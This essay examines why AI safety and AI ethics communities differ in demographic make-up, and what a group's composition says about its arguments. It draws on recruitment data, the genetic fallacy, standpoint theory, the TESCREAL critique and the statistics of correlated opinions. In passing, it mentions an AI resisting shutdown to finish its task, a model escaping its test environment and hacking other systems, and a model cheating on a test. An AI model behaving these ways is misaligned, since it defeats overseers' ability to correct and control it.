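*Why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, describes a common argument in AI safety that anyone who brings in "two other people like me" has doubled their impact. The post objects that if everybody recruited, nobody would do the research. The words "like me" matter more than this objection for the make-up of the field, because recruiters tend to find people who resemble them.

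Hiring can have the same effect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet".

Where a group advertises can skew its membership even when everyone is equally interested. Suppose a university has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and five per cent of each would join an AI safety group if they heard about it. The organisers advertise only in computing classes, where they reach 400 men and 100 women. Twenty men and five women join, so the group is 80 per cent male.

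Recruitment through friends can then keep a group mostly male. Suppose a group has 20 men and five women, and each member brings in one friend. If nine in ten of the men's friends are men and three in five of the women's friends are women, the men bring in 18 men and two women, and the women bring in two men and three women. The newcomers are again 20 men and five women.

If the organisers had also told the 600 men and 900 women they missed, another 30 men and 45 women would have joined, and the group would have had 50 of each. So if narrow channels cause the imbalance, it should shrink as the channels widen, which researchers can test.

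### Replies from the field, and newer entrants

People in AI safety have accepted a good deal of this criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues on the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims. Jason Schukraft, who answered questions about the Open Philanthropy contest, wrote that he worried about groupthink in homogeneous communities and expected most entries to come from people who shared his colleagues' outlook. He also feared that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that some newcomers are confused by the arguments but leave believing the conclusions. A lawyer said in a reply published by Transformer that funders who count how many people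 convert to full-time safety work appeal to a specific mindset.

In the field's defence, Transformer points out that AI safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, so a tight social network is unsurprising. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". If he is right, outsiders helped make the field insular. Most of these defences, however, concern shared opinions and habits rather than sex or race.

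More ways to join have since opened. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its fellowship since early 2025. The share of women among MATS applicants rose over roughly the same period, as would be expected if narrow channels had been keeping women out, but a change in who is interested could also explain it. About the same share of male and female applicants met the MATS mentors' standard, so the male majority among those who met it came almost entirely from the male majority among applicants.

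Researchers know much less about race and region. Transformer describes the field as highly concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Programmes for women, Black researchers or people in the Global South do not appear to have published how many of their participants go on to work in AI safety.

### How AI ethics formed

Nobody appears to have made a comparable field study of AI ethics, so the evidence comes from short histories and first-hand accounts. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace the field to older research on how algorithms affect society, which gained momentum when systems in everyday use began to cause visible, documented harm. Bristow and colleagues also trace it to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, a branch of social science that examines how research and technology develop.

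The early subjects help to explain who joined. Ahmed's examples include hiring software trained on the CVs of mostly white men from elite universities, and police face recognition that led to the arrest of the wrong person. She also cites *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks's book on algorithms that decide who receives welfare or housing. A civil rights lawyer or a scholar of poverty could come to any of these subjects without a prior interest in AI, but there are few such ways to come to reward hacking.

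Some researchers joined because of their own experiences. Joy Buolamwini has said that when she was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She later wrote the 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis systems with Timnit Gebru.

In *Abstracted Away* (2026), three researchers describe a less dramatic way of joining. They felt alienated in computational AI research and looked for a place where colleagues would treat their concerns as respectable questions. They found one another, mentors who had had similar experiences, and a group of critical technology scholars based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. One of the three hosted a reading group there on a paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, which argues that eugenic ideas underlie the pursuit of human-level AI.

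This is close to the path of Ahmed's imaginary student, with a reading group at an elite university, an influential text and relief at finding like-minded people. Other parts of AI ethics also rely on personal networks. Jenna Burrell, Metcalf's co-editor, told Hendrix that she had found papers for their journal issue by asking people she knew. The institute that Gebru founded combines research with community building, according to TIME. Anyone who objects to AI safety because it recruits through friends and reading groups would have to object to AI ethics too.

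First-hand accounts come from people who joined the field and stayed. They leave out people who were harmed by an algorithm but went into other work, such as nursing. The accounts therefore show that experience of harm can lead people into AI ethics, but not how often it does.

### Six explanations of the demographic gap

Researchers and commentators have offered at least six reasons why the two communities might differ in make-up, and each implies a testable prediction.

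| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Recruitment channels | As a field widens its channels, its members come to resemble the wider pool of interested people |
| Academic discipline | The gap disappears among people trained in the same discipline |
| Money | Paid places bring in people from poorer families, and new funding changes which field people choose |
| Exposure to harm | Groups that AI is more likely to harm worry more about present harms and more often work on them |
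| Attitudes to risk | Men and women weigh unlikely disasters differently, whatever they believe about AI |
| Belief in powerful AI | More men than women expect it, and the gap disappears among people with the same expectations |

Data on MATS applicants provide the best test so far of the prediction about recruitment channels, and they are consistent with it but don't prove it. No one appears to have tried a cleaner test, which would be to send the same invitation to equal numbers of randomly chosen men and women with similar training and count how many of each apply.

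Academic field largely explains why AI safety is so male, because the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 had nearly the same share of men as AI researchers in general. It explains less of the difference between safety and ethics, since Tint found that women were more common on ethics topics even within natural language processing. Something besides training must lead women towards those topics, or men away from them.

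Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics to test how discipline affects their opinions. Most were recruited through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The sample included 32 technical researchers, 26 people who studied AI with social science methods, 25 who worked on governance and 10 who worked on philosophy. The technical researchers collaborated less with other disciplines than the social scientists and governance specialists did. They also did less research with human participants than the social scientists, and saw less use for it.

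Opinions about danger did not divide in the same way. Respondents rated the risk of four scenarios: the loss of programming skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring, and human extinction. Ratings did not differ significantly between disciplines for any of the four. This fits poorly with the idea that social scientists choose ethics because they think extinction is far-fetched. However, with only about 30 people per group, the survey could have missed a difference of half a point on a five-point scale. People who attend a conference for both communities may also be unusually open to each other's worries. Of the 93 respondents, 85 worked in North America or Europe, so geography separated them little.

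Money could explain the size of the AI safety field more easily than its make-up. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the belief in human-level AI as a route to utopia attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and the main funder of Transformer, has given more than $205 million to groups working on "transformative AI" since January 2024. Ten foundations jointly pledged about as much for work on present harms in November 2023. Ahmed may well be right, but these totals don't settle it, because they compare money given with money promised and leave out AI safety's other funders. The imbalance could also grow. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* predicts that share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI, together with OpenAI's new foundation, will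 provide an unprecedented amount for EA causes.

None of this explains why the people who take the money tend to be men. The funders would have to find recruits through male networks, or the jobs would have to suit people who can afford an insecure career. Fellowships now remove some of the financial risk. MATS, for example, offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. It is unknown whether this brings in people from poorer families, because neither community's surveys appear to cover family income.

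The evidence for the exposure-to-harm explanation is mixed. Among AI researchers, women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry, as the explanation predicts. But Black Americans are less pessimistic about AI than white Americans, and Acuna and Liang found no clear difference in the share of Black authors between ethics conferences and other computing conferences. Exposure may affect which subject a researcher picks more than it affects what the public thinks. Bristow and colleagues also report Emily Bender's counterpart to this explanation, that elites fear extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". The polls offer little support for this or for Crawford's version of the argument.

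Attitudes to risk could make men either more or less likely to join AI safety. Research on the white male effect suggests that men take hazards less seriously than women, but that alone would lead to fewer men in the field, not more. Men in effective altruism were also more willing than women to support projects with a small chance of a very large effect. Preventing extinction is a project of that kind, so this preference would better explain why the field has more men. The result comes only from effective altruists, and no one appears to have asked AI ethics researchers the same question.

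Bristow and colleagues describe belief in powerful AI as arguably one of the root differences between the two communities. They say people in AI safety generally think developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Among AI researchers in general, those who think human-level AI is inevitable are also more likely to name existential risk. But this belief could explain a difference between men and women only if it were more common among men. The closest evidence is that Grace and colleagues found that women in AI research expect less extreme outcomes, but they have not published the size of the difference.

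It is also unclear whether people enter AI safety because of their beliefs or acquire those beliefs there. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew AI safety's theoretical concepts far better than academics and people in industry did, but knew some difficult machine learning ideas less well. Only about ten safety researchers were included, but the pattern suggests that they had a separate education. The link between engagement in EA and support for longtermist causes is similarly ambiguous, since conviction may lead to engagement or result from it.

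Researchers could distinguish between several of these explanations by surveying people who had just entered either field. They would need to ask how these people first heard of the subject, what they had studied, how much money their parents had, whether an automated system had ever harmed them, and what they expected of AI.

### People who fit neither stereotype

Bristow and colleagues challenge the two stereotypes. The stereotypical ethics researcher thinks the problems are social, regards recent excitement about AI as hype and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical safety researcher thinks the problems are technical and the excitement is justified, and sees developers as partly trapped by competition between companies and countries.

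Opinions also differ on many other questions, including whether AI companies have too much power, whether anyone should be able to download powerful models and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. A person could fear that humans will lose control of AI within ten years and still think that companies exploit this fear to escape rules on copyright and surveillance. Bristow and colleagues also list groups that belong to neither camp, such as AI security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people in poorer countries, where most of humanity lives.

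The paper focuses especially on "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side is right about something, such as ethics researchers who grant that some recent progress in AI is real and safety researchers who criticise colleagues for dismissing harms short of extinction. The paper does not count these people, so it shows that they exist but not how common they are. It also withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every example of hostility between the camps.

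*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) has 20 authors, including staff of the AI Now Institute, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. Torres told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement around human-level AI, much of it on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics and social justice. Torres's upbringing and education were the same before and after the change, so demographic background did not cause it.

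## What a group's composition says about its arguments

Émile Torres's background does not show whether AI safety or AI ethics has the better arguments. People are more willing to judge a whole community by its members, sometimes with good reason. Doing so properly means describing who holds a view, explaining why they hold it, and then judging whether it is true. Surveys and author counts provide the description, and studies of recruitment help with the explanation, but judging whether the view is true requires separate evidence. If most alignment researchers are men who heard about the field from friends, that does not change the chance that AI will kill everyone.

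### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany passed the first one, and the tobacco industry brought this up when other countries considered bans. But smoke harms bystanders no matter who discovered that it does. The mistake is to confuse how someone came to a belief with what justifies it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010) traces this distinction back at least to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1938.

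Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a belief's origin can still be relevant. A belief gains support if a reliable process produced it, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight. A belief from an unreliable process, such as consulting a toy that answers at random, lacks that support but could still be true. A belief's origin counts against it only if the process is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to disagree with his parents about everything.

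By this standard, anyone who dismisses the fear of extinction because affluent white men hold it would have to show that affluent white men are usually wrong about such dangers. White men tend to rate hazards lower than other people do, which, if anything, makes it harder to dismiss their alarm as a habit.

A more realistic worry is that people would have held a belief whether or not it was true. If a man shouts every night that his house is on fire, his neighbours learn nothing from hearing him tonight, although the house may be burning. An alarm is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more likely when the danger is real. Suppose a community is three times as likely to raise the alarm about a real danger as about an imaginary one. A listener who thought the danger had a five per cent chance of being real should then raise that to about 14 per cent, because the odds go from 1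 to 19 to 3 to 19. If ideology, money or friendship would have produced the alarm either way, the listener should stay at five per cent.

Klement shows that an explanation of this kind can defeat arguments that use the belief itself as evidence. The extinction statement of May 2023 was one sentence and a list of names, with no reasons, so it persuades people only if they think the signatories agreed because of what they know. It would be weaker if something else better explained why they signed. But that explanation wouldn't affect the argument that a capable AI system might resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task, since this argument doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

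The ethics community faces the same challenge. Nobody who answered the small FAccT questionnaire described themselves as conservative or libertarian, and a sceptic could say that such a group would find discrimination in AI whether or not it was there. If so, agreement among ethics researchers would be poor evidence that AI is biased. The group's politics would not weaken an audit that measures how often commercial software misclassifies dark-skinned women, because anyone can repeat the audit.

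The one real difference between the two kinds of belief is what can cause them. When face-detection software failed to detect Joy Buolamwini's face, the failure helped cause her belief in the problem, which Klement would count as support. A future extinction can't cause anyone's belief today, so people who expect one have to infer it from current systems and theory. Their case therefore depends more on reasoning that others need to check. Buolamwini's experience is limited evidence too, since one person's encounter with one program can't show how common such failures are or whether they are AI's most important problem.

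### Standpoint theory

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, gives a more general reason to care about who does research. When different scientists repeat an experiment, they can detect values and assumptions on which they differ, because those differences stand out against results that stay the same. Repeating the experiment does not reveal an assumption they all share. Harding argues that if a profession excludes women and Black people, its members are unlikely to notice racist or sexist assumptions that benefit them all.

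Her remedy is to begin research from the lives of people with little power. One of her examples comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who pointed out that women did most of the caring for bodies and homes. This freed men in ruling groups for abstract work, and the better women did the caring, the less men saw it as work. Starting from women's lives led Smith to ask why this work fell to women and how the arrangement affected the economy and the state.

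The health-care algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical need is a plausible example of the same problem in AI. Developers who had always been able to get treatment might all accept that measure, and so might a second team with similar lives. A patient who had gone without care because she couldn't afford it would have an obvious reason to object.

In Harding's standpoint theory, marginalised lives supply research problems and agendas, "not the solutions". She says that starting from these lives is necessary for the most objective research but doesn't guarantee it. Anyone can start from them. Harding credits Hegel, who was not a slave, and Marx, who was not a factory worker, with insights that came from thinking about the lives of people who were. She also rejects the idea that every group has its own truth. Her theory therefore gives no grounds to reject an argument about superintelligence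 because a white man made it, but it does give reason to ask which questions he and his colleagues never thought of.

Female AI researchers are more likely than male ones to name bias as their greatest worry, which fits her claim about questions. But her evidence that better questions lead to better answers comes mostly from biology and social science, where sexism had distorted research on women. It is less clear how much a researcher's social position affects a technical result, such as whether a model cheats on a test.

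It is also unclear what starting from marginalised lives would mean for extinction, which would kill everybody. One possibility is to start from the people who bear the risk without any say in it, who include nearly everyone outside a few companies and governments. Starting there raises questions about consent that a researcher inside an AI laboratory might not ask.

Harding's "strong objectivity" requires researchers to study themselves as critically as they study their subject. AI ethics needs this too, because its studies have relied heavily on Western participants. Harding might be less troubled by the shortage of conservatives, because she favours the perspectives of people with less power and thinks values that advance democracy have improved research. But her point about repetition applies to any assumption that everyone in a field shares, including a political one.

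### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

Timnit Gebru and Torres examined the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI rather than the demographics of the people pursuing it. Their 2024 paper groups seven of these ideas under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance human beings), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the argument published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, traces much of the motivation for building AGI to the British and American eugenics movement. It argues that the movement's racism, sexism and class prejudice remain widespread among people building AGI, that the systems they build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" helps them avoid accountability.

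*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes the evidence Gebru and Torres drew from the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They found that twentieth-century eugenicists had developed transhumanism, which is closely connected to the other six ideas in the bundle. They also quote objectionable statements by prominent members, describe a fixation on IQ, and say that a group of current and former billionaires has contributed tens of billions of dollars. They treat promises of an AI utopia and warnings of an AI apocalypse as closely related, because some of the same people make both. They accept that not everyone working on AGI holds these views.

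The historical part of this case is its weakest argument against today's claims. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and people don't reject correlation because of him. If prejudice persists among people building AI, it affects their decisions today, and researchers can look for its effects in hiring, training data and products.

Gebru and Torres's best argument is that no one can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and should not be used for. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose. Engineers can debate this argument, which resembles the fear in AI safety that developers are building systems they can't control, without knowing about Galton or the rest of the history in the paper.

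Ozy Brennan agrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future, and people who talk mostly to one another may not notice that these assumptions are controversial. Harding makes a similar point about shared beliefs.

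Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting them all. Effective altruists can find the arguments about AI risk convincing without being transhumanists. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which itself criticises how people talk about AGI, similarly warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Bristow and colleagues separate the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. On their account, the TESCREAL ideas belong to one conception, and critics can replace it with a better one without giving up on safety.

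Brennan thinks the main disagreement is over facts. A person who thinks AI could cause extinction within 30 years will put AI first, and a person who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either of them thinks about future generations. This is right about many activists, who fear for people now alive. But it doesn't fully explain the whole movement, since effective altruists' beliefs about the long-term future predict which causes they favour.

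*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is an example of explaining why people hold a belief instead of assessing whether it is true. The paper places Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hinton among the "cyberlibertarians", and describes existential risks as imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems and reinforce calls for unregulated progress. Even if the label were accurate, it wouldn't show that the threats are imaginary. It also fits Yudkowsky badly, because cyberlibertarians oppose regulation and he has supported, as Brennan notes, a hypothetical treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing advanced AI.

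### Cremer and Kemp on existential-risk research

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is a more detailed critique from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp were researchers at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that studied existential risk, and they called that study vital. They criticized what they named the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being.

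Cremer and Kemp argued that few people combine utilitarian and transhumanist views. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, which received 760 responses, 90 per cent of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp conceded that how representative an approach is doesn't show whether it is right. But they argued that relying on one unusual outlook is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is correct, and that this outlook has already affected the field's methods.

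Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe, for example, includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which most people would probably find absurd.

Values can also determine the result of a seemingly neutral calculation. Suppose a project reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people if humanity stays on Earth. If those people count equally, the same project saves ten billion lives on average, over a million times as many, even though the estimate of the risk is the same.

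Cremer and Kemp also objected that the field studied a short list of hazards one at a time and prioritised AI partly because nobody could rule out the ways it might kill everyone. Climate researchers, by contrast, also examine how exposed and vulnerable societies are, and whether societies' responses create new dangers. Cremer and Kemp criticised leading authors for recommending research on safe AGI while largely dismissing the option of stopping or delaying its development.

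These objections concern methods, so readers can check them without knowing anything about the researchers. It is harder to show that the field's narrow membership caused the problems. A field can evidently change its recommendations a great deal without first changing its demographics. Within two years of the critique, people worried about extinction were circulating the best-known call for a pause in AI development, although the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 were still overwhelmingly male.

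Cremer and Kemp argue that a more varied field would do better, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers is more accurate than a less diverse one, even if its individual members are less accurate. This result concerns differences in how people approach problems, and sex and race are rough guides to those differences. A research group could have equal numbers of men and women and still share every important assumption. Recruiting people who disagree about the technology would address this more directly, though recruiting more widely by sex and race might also bring in some of that disagreement.

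### Whether the arguments depend on who makes them

The simplest reply to all these critiques is that anyone can examine the arguments for existential risk directly. Swoboda and colleagues examine popular arguments against taking the risk seriously, including the distraction argument, in the same way. Evidence from AI systems also doesn't depend on who reports it. If a model escapes its test environment and hacks other systems, that is evidence of poor control, although getting from there to extinction takes many further steps.

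Few people have the time or training to check a technical argument about AI systems that don't yet exist, so most have to rely on someone else's judgement. The composition of the group making the argument matters more to them than to a specialist who can follow every step. It also affects which objections get raised, and therefore which ones other people can consider.

The polls and the list of signatories to the extinction statement show that many people who don't fit the stereotype also fear extinction. This counts against the theory that only privileged men could find the danger believable, but not against sceptics who think everyone has made the same mistake. Likewise, most of the AI researchers who named bias as their greatest worry were men, so that concern isn't simply a product of being female.

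### Experts who choose their own subject

People usually turn to experts when they can't assess an argument themselves, but experts choose what to work on. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think AI poses a serious risk of extinction. Thirty of them go to work on preventing it, as do nine of the other 900. Of these 39 specialists, 77 per cent consider the risk serious, compared with 10 per cent of all 1,000 researchers. A survey of the specialists would find strong agreement even though none of them had learned anything new.

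The same reasoning applies to algorithmic bias. People who think biased software is a serious problem are more likely to spend their careers on it, so a large majority at an ethics conference would call it serious even if the research had changed nobody's mind.

Departures can increase agreement within a group. A researcher who stops believing in the danger has less reason to stay, and colleagues may make her feel unwelcome. Torres, for example, would no longer appear in a survey of AI safety researchers.

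Self-selection also affects what people publish. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops the case against worrying about existential risk, naming a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one exception. A researcher who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to spend years refuting it. The shortage of rebuttals is therefore weak evidence that the arguments for existential risk are sound, just as a shortage of papers playing down algorithmic bias would be weak evidence that the bias is severe.

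Specialists can be right about a danger even if worry about it drew them to the field. A seismologist who chose the subject because earthquakes seemed dangerous is still correct that they are. Specialists also learn things that other people don't know. To separate the effects of learning from those of selection, researchers could record people's opinions before they enter a field and follow them for several years, including those who leave.

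Surveys of the wider profession avoid part of this problem. Most of the AI researchers who estimated the chance of extinction in 2023 had not chosen safety as their subject. But they had chosen AI, and people who expect a technology to do great harm may avoid working on it, which would bias the survey's estimates downwards.

### How many independent opinions a group provides

Agreement is also weaker evidence when people share their sources. A hundred witnesses who all read the same newspaper story add little to the story itself. Statisticians can quantify how much shared sources weaken the evidence.

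Suppose *n* people each estimate something, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the group's average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent people would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the group is worth:

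*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 100 people with a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), so the group counts as about 3.3 independent people.

| People | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the opinions in a group have a correlation of *r*, the group provides no more evidence than 1/*r* independent opinions, however large it is. At a correlation of 0.3, an open letter with 30,000 signatures is hardly better evidence than one with 100. The same limit applies to a thousand ethics researchers who trained in similar departments and cite the same studies.

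A mixed group can provide more independent opinions than a group of the same size from one field. Suppose 50 of the 100 people come from AI safety and 50 from AI ethics, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them. They are equivalent to about 6.4 independent opinions, almost twice as many as 100 people from one field. If the correlation between the groups is 0.1, the figure falls to 4.8. This is the best statistical case for diversity, but it depends on people making different mistakes. A woman and a man who learned about AI risk from the same course may add less to each other's judgement than two men who learned about it separately.

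The 0.3 is only an illustration, and no one appears to have measured the correlation in either community. Measuring it would be difficult because the formula concerns errors, and people may also agree because they have all seen good evidence, as astronomers do that the Earth orbits the Sun. The formula also assumes that shared errors are as likely to be too high as too low, but specialists choose their own subject and so tend to lean towards thinking it is serious.

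### Who should set the priorities

A group's composition bears more directly on who should decide how to respond to a danger. An all-male team of engineers might correctly calculate that a dam has a one per cent chance of failing within ten years, but it would still be unfair for them alone to decide whether the villagers below should live with that risk.

Cremer and Kemp call the field of existential risk elitist because its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, billionaires provide much of its money, and its members advise governments. People also bring different values to decisions about AI. Someone who hopes technology will overcome the limits of human biology may see a long delay in developing AI as a terrible loss, while someone content with ordinary human life may see it as sensible caution. They could agree on the probability of extinction and still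 want opposite policies.

Present harms raise the same issue. Auditors can measure how often a welfare agency's software wrongly flags honest claimants for fraud and how often it misses real fraud. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, and ethics researchers have no more right than software engineers to choose the balance on everyone's behalf. The claimants should have a say, even if they would choose the same balance as the researchers.

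Cremer and Kemp propose surveys, citizens' assemblies and wider recruitment. They also expect democracy to prevent some disasters, because ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people to slightly improve the odds of a distant utopia.

One objection is that a funder who waited for majority support could never back a neglected cause. Both algorithmic bias and extinction from AI were minority concerns before small groups of researchers took them up. This is a good reason to let people study unpopular subjects with private money, but a much weaker reason to let them decide which AI systems everyone else must live with.

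Giving the public more influence wouldn't clearly favour either community, since most Americans worry more about other AI issues than about bias or extinction. Americans are also only about four per cent of the people extinction would kill. People in other countries who already live with American AI systems have no vote on how companies build them.
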